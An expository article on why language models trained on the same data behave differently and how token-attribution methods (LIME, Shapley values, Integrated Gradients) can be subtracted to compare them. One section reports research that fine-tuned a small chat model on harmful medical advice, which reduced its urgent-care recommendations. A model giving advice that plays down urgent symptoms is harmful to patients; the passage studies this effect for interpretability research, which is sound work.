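# Explaining how two language models trained on the same data differ in behaviour

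## What has to be explained when two models share their training data

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most current models take a sequence of tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which number from millions to trillions. Training sets these weights. A training program feeds the network batches of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large general collection of text, then fine-tune the pretrained weights on a smaller set chosen for a task or a style of answer.

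A model's weights start as random numbers, and the training program shuffles the data before feeding it in. A number called the random seed determines these random elements, so changing only the seed produces a different model. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a survey of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) class the seed among the arbitrary choices of model design, whose effects developers see only after training.

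Two models trained on the same data can therefore get similar test scores and still answer some inputs differently. Each such input is called a disagreement. Test scores don't show where the models disagree or why, which matters to anyone who has to choose between them or replace one with the other.

### Three cases of comparison

"The same data" covers three situations, and they support different conclusions.

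In the simplest case, a developer trains two models with the same architecture, data and settings but different random seeds, so any difference in their behaviour is due to chance.

In another, the data stay fixed while the architecture or the training method changes. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a training dataset and returns a model. The function includes the choice of architecture and optimisation method. Since it is partly random, the paper compares the whole classes of models that two algorithms produce, because comparing two single runs would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the seed.

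Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, give a recent instance. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, an architecture built on attention, which lets the network look back at any earlier token. Olmo Hybrid 7B combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state forward through the text. The two models have closely matched data and training recipes. For every token xᵢ in a set of texts, Li and Merrill computed the gap

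Δᵢ = log p_hybrid(xᵢ | earlier tokens) − log p_transformer(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

which is positive where the hybrid gave the actual next token a higher probability. In prose the gap averaged 0.0384 on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 on function words such as "the" and "of". (A gap of 0.04 means about 4% more probability.) It nearly vanished on long repeated phrases, which a model can predict by copying. In a synthetic test that asked for the right closing bracket, the transformer did better. So one model has the lower average error, and the average conceals a good deal about where each is stronger. Architecture does not change everything, though. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, a 2025 paper of that title, covers 1,418 model snapshots, including transformers and two other designs trained on one web corpus,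 and its finding is the one in the title.

The remaining case is a model and its updated version, which share only part of their data because the update adds some. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that studying the updated model alone cannot show what the update changed, because a word that strongly affects its answers now may have done so before. Model diffing is the study of what differs between two models, instead of each alone. It is named after the "diffs" that programmers read when they review changes to software. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, the term sometimes refers only to changes made by fine-tuning.

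### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The best-known demonstration that seeds matter uses BERT, a text-reading model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

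On held-out MNLI examples, the copies looked interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that guess from shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. On sentences with subject and object swapped in this way, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%. But they performed similarly on five of the six main HANS categories, and all scored 4% or less on passive sentences with overlapping words. The difference could not show up on MNLI because its test examples come from the same source as its training examples, where guessing from shared words usually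 gives the right label.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that such similar runs end so far apart because training can settle in many equally good low points of the error, and chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues fits this conjecture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that copies that handled the overlap sentences and copies that failed on them lie in separate basins, or low-error regions, of the space of possible weights.

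Those 100 copies shared almost all their starting weights. Repeating the pretraining as well takes far more computation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for small models, adding 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens, and the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly stable. Only two runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training error.

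The individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement with the run that used seed 0 peaked near 0.7 early in training, when the models probably all favoured the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5. If answers spread evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions. These models are weak, and weak models have more wrong answers to differ over, so this figure should not be applied to strong models.

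*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the models became less alike even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly became more alike, while the smallest differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Predictions of frequent words and function words converged, and the largest remaining differences were on rare words and content words.

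### Two sentiment classifiers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one pretrained model twice to classify reviews as positive or negative, using the same labelled reviews but a different random seed each time. The resulting models, A and B, are each 92% accurate on 10,000 test reviews, but they disagree on 600 of them.

The other counts follow from these figures. Each classifier is wrong on 800 reviews. Because there are only two labels, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree. If both are wrong on w reviews, then each is wrong alone on 800 − w. Together these make up the 600 disagreements, so 1,600 − 2w = 600 and w = 500.

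| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 8,900 | 300 |
| **A wrong** | 300 | 500 |

A and B disagree on 600 reviews: 300 that only A gets wrong and 300 that only B gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same because these two counts are equal, and it could be the same if they disagreed on 60 reviews or on 1,000. If their errors were independent, they would share only 64 errors and disagree on 1,472 reviews, so A and B are far more alike than unrelated classifiers of the same accuracy. Even so, the classification depends on the seed for 6% of reviews.

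Real pairs of models show a similar pattern. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the sentiment task SST2, the models averaged 95.73% accuracy, and pairs agreed on 98.1% of the examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% and varied by only about a quarter of a point between seeds, yet pairs agreed on only 94.8% of the answers. Relative to their errors, A and B disagree more often than the pairs on either of these tasks. On COPA, which has little training data, agreement fell to about 68%, though accuracy also varied widely between seeds.

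### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem in 2001. Many models can fit the same data about equally well and yet suggest different accounts of it, and Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best:

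R_ε = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }.

Nobody can list this set for a neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an empirical Rashomon set, which contains the models from a trained pool that perform within ε of the best one. With ε at 1.2 percentage points, all 100 BERT copies belong to one such set.

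The models in a large set may disagree little. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 models on tabular and image data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often left fewer models within the tolerance than changing the data order, but those models disagreed more. Models can also make the same prediction for different reasons, so the difference in their reasons is a third thing to measure, along with the size of the set and the disagreement within it.

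Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved a limit on how often two models of similar accuracy can disagree. If the best model has error R, a model whose error is within ε of R can disagree with it on at most a share 2R + ε of the examples. This is because, with two labels, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. For A and B the limit is 2 × 0.08, or 1,600 reviews, which they would reach only if they shared no errors. More accurate models therefore have less room to disagree, but the room is seldom negligible. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it on over 17% of the people. Across all the models within that 1%, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of the people.

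They searched for the available model that disagreed most, so these are worst cases. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) also sought out such pairs in *VERBA*, perturbing simple classifiers until 15 to 30% of the outputs differed while accuracy stayed within five points. Retraining with a new seed involves no search for disagreement, and for A and B it produced well under half the disagreement that the limit allows.

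### What an account of the difference has to do

An explanation of a model can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why A classified a particular review as negative. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many inputs, such as A's tendency to treat any mention of a refund as a complaint. Explanations of differences can also be local or global, covering either why A and B disagree on a single review or what the 600 reviews have in common.

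In either form, an account of the difference should meet four demands.

1. A person can read it. The complete list of differences between A's weights and B's is exact and tells a reader nothing.
2. Its terms mean the same for both models. "A relies on pattern 12 and B on pattern 40" is no comparison until someone shows whether the two patterns are the same thing.
3. It tracks the behavioural difference. It should separate the 600 disputed reviews from the 9,400 on which A and B agree, and ideally help a reader guess which way each model will go on a new one.
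4. It exceeds retraining variation, the amount by which explanations differ between models trained alike except for the seed.

Ciaperoni and colleagues set much the same requirements for explaining an update. They ask for a shared measurement space and claims that a reader can understand. They also want an explanation to play down differences that persist when behaviour stays the same, and to use placebo controls to separate the effect of the update from ordinary drift.

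The fourth demand is the easiest to skip, because meeting it means training more models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this step to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. It reran a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found that the scores spread about twice as widely as the usual error bar suggested. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored 0.73 or 0.82 on a harmfulness benchmark depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case tested, so the direction of the effect was safe to report, but a gap of 0.05 between two fine-tuning recipes would not have been. The same caution applies to the Olmo comparison, because models that differ only in their seed also diverge most on content words.

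A and B need separate treatment because retraining variation is what makes them differ. An explanation of their differences applies to those two runs and doesn't support any claim about the training recipe. It can still fail to meet the demand if the explanations differ no more on reviews where A and B disagree than on reviews where they agree.

The usual methods of explanation fall into three families, all of which began as ways to explain one model at a time. Token scores give each input token a number for how much it contributed to an output. They address the question that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) phrases as "What in my input mattered?" Examples explain a prediction using other text, either a slightly edited input that changes the prediction (a counterfactual) or the training examples that most influenced it. Latent concepts are patterns in a model's activations,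 the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to which researchers attach readable labels afterwards.

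## Token scores: how they are computed and subtracted between two models

A straightforward way to compare two models with token scores is to score the same text under both and subtract one score from the other. For the review classifiers A and B, a convenient output to use is the log-odds of a positive review, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a model gives to "positive". The log-odds are above zero when p is greater than 0.5 and below zero when it is less. We write f for A's log-odds on a review and g for B's.

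To measure what a token contributed, a method has to compare the review with a version that lacks the token. It can delete the word, replace it with something neutral, or average over words that might have stood there, and no single choice is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and concludes that they all rest on such assumptions, so a score is meaningful only relative to the choices behind it. Three widely used methods, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, each make the choice differently.

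### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without access to its internals. It approximates the classifier near one text by a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For a review of n different words, the steps are these:

1. Make many copies of the review and delete a random set of words from each. Describe each copy by a list z, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is gone.
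2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the more of the review the copy keeps.
4. Find the numbers w₀, w₁, …, wₙ that minimise Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ]², with at most K of the word weights different from zero.

The weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores. The cap K keeps the list short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues pick the K words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, then fit those words' weights by least squares.

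The weighting needs the most care. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved that the scores settle on fixed values if there are enough copies (the software makes 5,000 by default). But those values depend on a bandwidth setting that controls how fast the weight π falls as words are removed, and they know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a narrow bandwidth and a positive score at a wider one.

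### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are tokens. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. The score of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n tokens in which exactly the tokens of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output when token i joins the text, over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive.

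Suppose that for the two-word review "not bad", A's log-odds are 0 with neither word, −0.5 with "not" alone, −2 with "bad" alone and +1 with both. Adding "not" changes the log-odds by −0.5 if it is added first and by +3 if it is added after "bad", so its score is the average, +1.25. Adding "bad" changes them by −2 if it is added first and by +1.5 if it is added after "not", so its score is −0.25. The scores add up to +1, the full change from the empty review to "not bad".

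Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on these values. They proved that these are the only additive scores that sum to the output, give a missing token zero, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a token contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other tokens are present, its score in the first model must be at least as high. However, a token can have a higher score in one model and still contribute less there in some contexts.

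A review of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so computing exact Shapley values is impractical for most texts. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights π(z) that make the solution give Shapley values. Methods also differ in how they define v(S). A method can replace the removed words with reference values regardless of the remaining words, or average only over replacements that fit the remaining words. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two definitions generally give different scores when features depend on each other, as words in a sentence do.

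### Integrated Gradients

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of these numbers shifts slightly. Using the gradient directly as a score fails wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

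Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding number is zero. This matches no real word, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. A program computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients, multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, and sums over each token's embedding numbers. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its true value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

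That total has a known true value because the scores satisfy completeness, meaning they sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values also satisfy completeness, with the empty text as the baseline, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole credit of 1, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same method for both, or it will partly measure the difference between the methods.

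### Subtracting one model's scores from the other's

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both linear in the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines linearity to mean that the scores of a weighted combination of models equal the same combination of their separate scores. The difference f − g is such a combination, with weights 1 and −1, so its scores equal the scores of f minus the scores of g.

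For Shapley values the proof takes one line. If both models treat missing tokens in the same way, then v_f(S) − v_g(S) = v_{f−g}(S) for every set S. The fractions in the formula depend only on the number of tokens, so they are identical for both models, and

φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(f − g).

The same holds for Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and the integral preserves it. Completeness then fixes the total:

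Σᵢ [φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g)] = [f(x) − g(x)] − [f(x′) − g(x′)].

The difference between the two sets of scores therefore explains f − g, a function whose output is the gap between the models' outputs. A developer can also run the method once on f − g directly, which guarantees that both models receive the same altered texts.

Suppose A and B both read the review "good but slow" and both output 0 on the baseline.

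| | good | but | slow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (f)** | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **B (g)** | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Difference (f − g)** | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Model A's log-odds are +1, or a 73% probability of "positive". Model B's are −1, or 27%, so the models disagree. The differences in token scores sum to 2, the gap between the two log-odds, and "good" and "slow" each account for half of it.

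"Slow" and "good" both have a difference of +1. "Slow" counts against the review in both models, but less so in A, while "good" counts in favour of the review in both models, and more so in A. A reader needs the separate scores as well as their difference to tell these cases apart.

The last bracket in the formula for the total is easy to forget. If A's log-odds on the baseline were +0.5, the same token scores would put A's output at +1.5 and the gap at 2.5, but the token differences would still sum to 2. The remaining 0.5 is the difference between the two models' baseline outputs, so it isn't assigned to any token.

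Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores are linear in the model, provided that LIME doesn't select words. If LIME is limited to K words, it may keep "slow" for model A and drop it for model B, and dropping a word is not the same as giving it a score of zero. LIME's scores also need not sum to the model's output.

### Equal scores from unequal models

Subtraction can come out as zero for every token although the models work differently. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains the word "late" and 0 if not, let x₂ do the same for "broken", and let two models rate how serious the complaint is:

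f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 2·x₁·x₂.

Model f adds one point for each word present. Model g gives two points if both words are present and zero otherwise. On a review with both words, each model outputs 2. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores of f are (1, 1). For g, the Shapley calculation gives a word 0 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, an average of 1. Integrated Gradients also gives each word ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1. The scores of g are therefore (1, 1) as well, and subtracting the two models' scores gives zero for each word.

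| Words present | f | g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "late" only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "broken" only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct, because the models agree on the review with both words and the zeros add up to a gap of zero. But the zeros don't mean that f and g treat the words the same way, since a review that contains only "late" gets 1 from f and 0 from g. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs, and f and g differ only in how the two words interact.

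*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance how its output responds to small changes to the input. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are usual. The paper suggests defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. Here, running f and g on the two one-word reviews answers the question immediately.

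LIME does separate this pair. In the procedure that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, every copy lacks at least one word, so g outputs 0 on all the copies and gets scores of 0, while f gets scores of about 1. However, the scores of g then sum to 0, although its output on the original text is 2.

One test of how far such failures matter in real language models was discouraging. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2b as a classifier. They masked the tokens with the highest scores and had another model fill the gaps to reverse the prediction. If the scores are good, this should be possible with few masked tokens. On movie-review sentences, with one of the gap-filling models, it took on average 45.7% of the tokens with Integrated Gradients, 44.1% with Kernel SHAP and 44.6% with a random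 choice. The test stopped at 50%. With a simpler score, the size of the gradient, it took only 33.5%. However, they used five points for Integrated Gradients, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that its inventors advise, so the test may be unfair to that method.

### What breaks the subtraction

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) turns the subtraction into a routine check for model updates. For both versions of a model, it scores the class that the new version predicts, using the same baseline. It then compares the sum of the score differences with the actual change in output. In tests on 45 pairs of small classifiers for tables and tiny images, the two matched exactly for five pairs. Several of those five differed only in the algorithm that searches for similar examples, which should not affect the output. For random forests, the sum was far from the actual change on average.

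Hemmat and Fatemi point out that the misses were to be expected, because their scores come from occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and is not complete. In the complaint example, occlusion gives g a score of 2 for each word, because removing either word lowers g's output by 2. The differences then sum to −2 even though the models' outputs are equal. The check also ignores any difference between the models' baseline outputs, so even a complete method would fail it if those outputs differed.

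Token scores cannot be subtracted one by one if the two models' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split the text differently. For example, one may keep "refunded" as a single token while the other splits it into "refund" and "ed". Adding up the scores within each word solves this and leaves the totals unchanged. A and B have the same tokenizer, but fine-tuning may have changed their embeddings, so f and g do not strictly take the same numbers as input. The derivation still holds if each token has a variable zᵢ that runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the token's own embedding in the model concerned). Both outputs are then functions of the same variables, and the score of each zᵢ equals the summed score of its token.

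The scores for both models must also use the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input and random draws from the training data among the common choices. If A's scores use one of these and B's use another, the differences no longer describe a single function. Choosing a shared baseline is slightly easier when the models have the same training data, because a draw from that data is an equally natural baseline for both.

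Subtracting scores can also mislead when the two models' outputs differ in scale. If B's log-odds were exactly twice A's on every review, the models would agree on every label, but every word with a nonzero score would still get a nonzero difference because B is more confident. Dividing each model's scores by their overall size removes this effect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this when they subtract a single model's scores for two possible labels. After the division, however, the differences no longer sum to the gap in output, so a developer has to choose between comparing the relative weight each model gives to words and accounting for the gap.

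Generated text is the hardest case because a language model picks each token from tens of thousands, whereas a classifier has a fixed set of labels. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed that even one such choice mixes several decisions. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary scores usually point to "from", which mostly explains the "-ing". They therefore scored input tokens by their effect on the gap between the model's outputs for the chosen token and a named alternative. This method picks out "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking". In their user study, such contrasts significantly improved people's predictions of which token the model would choose.

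Two models often write completely different answers. If one replies "Rest at home" and the other "Call a doctor", the first model's scores explain the word "Rest" and the second model's scores explain "Call". Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't explain either answer or the choice between them.

A partial remedy is to fix one answer y and score its log-probability under both models. This log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens,

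log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

so by linearity a prompt token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the separate tokens. One can also fix two answers, as Yin and Neubig fix two tokens, and ask what makes one model favour "Call a doctor" over "Rest at home" more than the other model does. Either way f and g are again outputs of the same kind. But the result depends on which answer the developer picks, and at least one model may be scoring words that it would never have written.

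### Choosing the better of two classifiers

People have used word scores to compare models since the first LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one. One learned from the original posts, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the words that would not help classify text from elsewhere. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the original training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

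| | Original posts | Cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on newsgroup test posts** | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| **Accuracy on new web pages about religion** | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could pick the better of two classifiers when test accuracy alone would have favoured the worse one. They recruited people online who knew the basics about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw six documents, with each classifier's six most important words side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people and combined one of two ways of scoring words with one of two ways of picking documents. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME scores on documents that an algorithm had picked to cover many important words without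 repetition.

This is good evidence that a reader can compare two models through word scores, under favourable conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues had built in the difference between the classifiers, and anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The classifiers had also learned from different versions of the data.

A simulation in the same paper is closer to the case of A and B. Ribeiro and colleagues trained pairs of random forests on the same data until they found pairs whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1% on the validation set but by at least 5% on the test set. Ten artificial features were informative during training and useless afterwards. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations. Over 800 runs, this user picked the better model more reliably with LIME than with a simpler scoring method. But the simulated user knew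 which features were artificial. When A and B disagree about "good but slow", none of the words are artificial, and a reader with all 600 disputed reviews would have thousands of differences to go through.

### A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues applied the subtraction to a generative model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model, on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged timely action. They measured how often it recommended urgent care by searching for key phrases in its replies to 93 prompts that described urgent situations.

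| Model | Urgent-care rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Control, fine-tuned on good advice | 36.6% |

The control model had the same fine-tuning settings and differed only in the quality of the advice. Its rate did not rise significantly, while the rate after bad advice fell by a statistically significant amount. So the harmful content lowered the rate, not fine-tuning itself.

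They then computed Integrated Gradients scores with a zero baseline for one representative prompt. In the updated model alone, "headache" had the highest score. After they subtracted the original model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase and "headache" a smaller one. "Mild" came top for all three random fine-tuning seeds, so the result is probably not due to chance in one run. It also fits the training data, which trained the model to treat symptoms as minor.

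Still, Ciaperoni and colleagues call such differences "primarily correlational". The subtraction identifies an input whose influence changed along with the behaviour. It does not establish what changed inside the model, or that the greater weight on "mild" is why the model stopped recommending urgent care. To get causal evidence they had to intervene. When they replaced the updated model's activations in one late layer with those of the original model, the urgent-care rate recovered from 10.8% to 22.6%. (They also found shifts in features that the two models share, a method that a later section describes.)

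Ciaperoni and colleagues call for matched prompts and target answers, but in their experiment they add up scores over the tokens of generated responses. If each model's own response was the target, some of the rise in "mild" may come from differences in the answers' wording.

They argue more broadly that comparing explanations is not enough, because two explanations can differ for reasons unrelated to the change under study. In another experiment, they added "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. The clause significantly raised the original model's urgent-care rate but hardly affected a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It had no significant effect on a control model fine-tuned on creative writing either, and the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in their response to it, so the weaker response may come from fine-tuning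 in general rather than from the bad advice. The same could be true of the "mild" result, which compares the updated model only with the original. Computing the scores for the control model would test this.

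## Why token scores do not add up to a readable comparison

The finding about "mild" rests on one prompt. To describe how two models differ in general, a developer has to compute scores for many texts, read them, and condense them into a summary short enough to use. The complaint that token scores do not scale can refer to any of these steps, but it is much more justified for some than for others.

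### Computing the scores

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) consider exact Shapley values infeasible to compute at around 30 features, and a 200-token review has about 10⁶⁰ subsets of its tokens.

In practice, programs sample the subsets. Zafar and colleagues follow the SHAP software, which runs the model on 2n + 2,048 altered texts for n tokens, or 2,448 for a 200-token review. If every review is that long, scoring the 600 disputed ones under both A and B takes 2.9 million runs, and scoring the whole test set takes 49 million. A graphics processor that classifies 1,000 reviews a second would finish the first job in 49 minutes and the second in under 14 hours, so the computing time is only an inconvenience for two classifiers like these. Integrated Gradients needs far fewer runs, because the number of points on its line doesn't depend on the length of the review.

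Scoring tokens takes many replies, which is a bigger obstacle when a developer can reach a large language model only through a paid service. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that scores parts of a prompt from the model's replies alone. The tool requests ten replies to each altered prompt and uses the share that meet some condition, such as containing "no", as the probability of a reply meeting it. At the SHAP software's usual sample size, scoring each word of a 200-word prompt separately would take 24,480 replies from each model.

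Methods that use the model's internals need much less computation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole fixed response with two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second masks the tokens under study. For each operation in the network, the method calculates how much the output changed between the two runs relative to the change in the input. It then multiplies these slopes backward from the response to the prompt. Each prompt token gets one signed score, and the scores sum to the change in the response's log-probability. Comparing two models on the same response therefore takes four runs and two backward passes.

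Liang and colleagues tested the scores on the language model Qwen3-8B by deleting the top-scored tokens and measuring how quickly the response's probability fell. Their method did best of the seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. An earlier method, FlashTrace, beat it on the three tasks that required looking up several keys at once.

Not every recent method runs this quickly. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives and reports taking 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds but lowered its quality score from 0.58 to 0.54. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values without exponential computation time by building a nearest-neighbour model to stand in for the language model. The values are exact for the stand-in, so a comparison of two language models would also depend on how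 well each stand-in fits its language model.

Interactions between tokens are harder to score than single tokens. As the complaint example showed, two models can have equal token scores and still combine the words differently, so a developer may want a score for each pair or triple. A text of 128 sentences has 341,376 triples of sentences, and *SPEX* (2025) reports that the running time of methods that list every combination "explodes" as the input grows. SPEX avoids the full list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many, and it reconstructs the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than single-token scores do. Single-token scores therefore miss measurable information, and a developer can recover part of it by running the model many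 times.

### Reading the scores

A and B have 240,000 token scores between them for the 600 disputed reviews, and 4 million for the whole test set. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's halves these figures, but a reader who spent one second on each of the 120,000 differences for the disputed reviews would still need 33 hours.

Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) note in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* that people who ask for an explanation usually want "a paragraph, a plot, or at most one page". Calderon and Reichart (2024) write in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that even one text can overwhelm a reader if it is long and every token has a score.

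Reading only a small sample saves time, and Ribeiro and colleagues had some success with six well-chosen documents. But Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) warn in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* that unrepresentative examples lead to false generalisations. If a model labels a sentence pair a contradiction and "not" has a very high score, the reader can't tell whether the model ignores the context whenever "not" appears. Finding out requires reading many more examples, which Ebert and colleagues call "tedious and often infeasible".

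The number of scores grows with each token a model generates. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification, with its own scores for all the tokens before it. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer produce 500,000 scores from prompt tokens to answer tokens, plus 124,750 from earlier answer tokens to later ones. The second group matters when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the prompt can then affect the final answer through the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of an earlier and a later token. This prompt and answer would need 1,124,250 entries per model.

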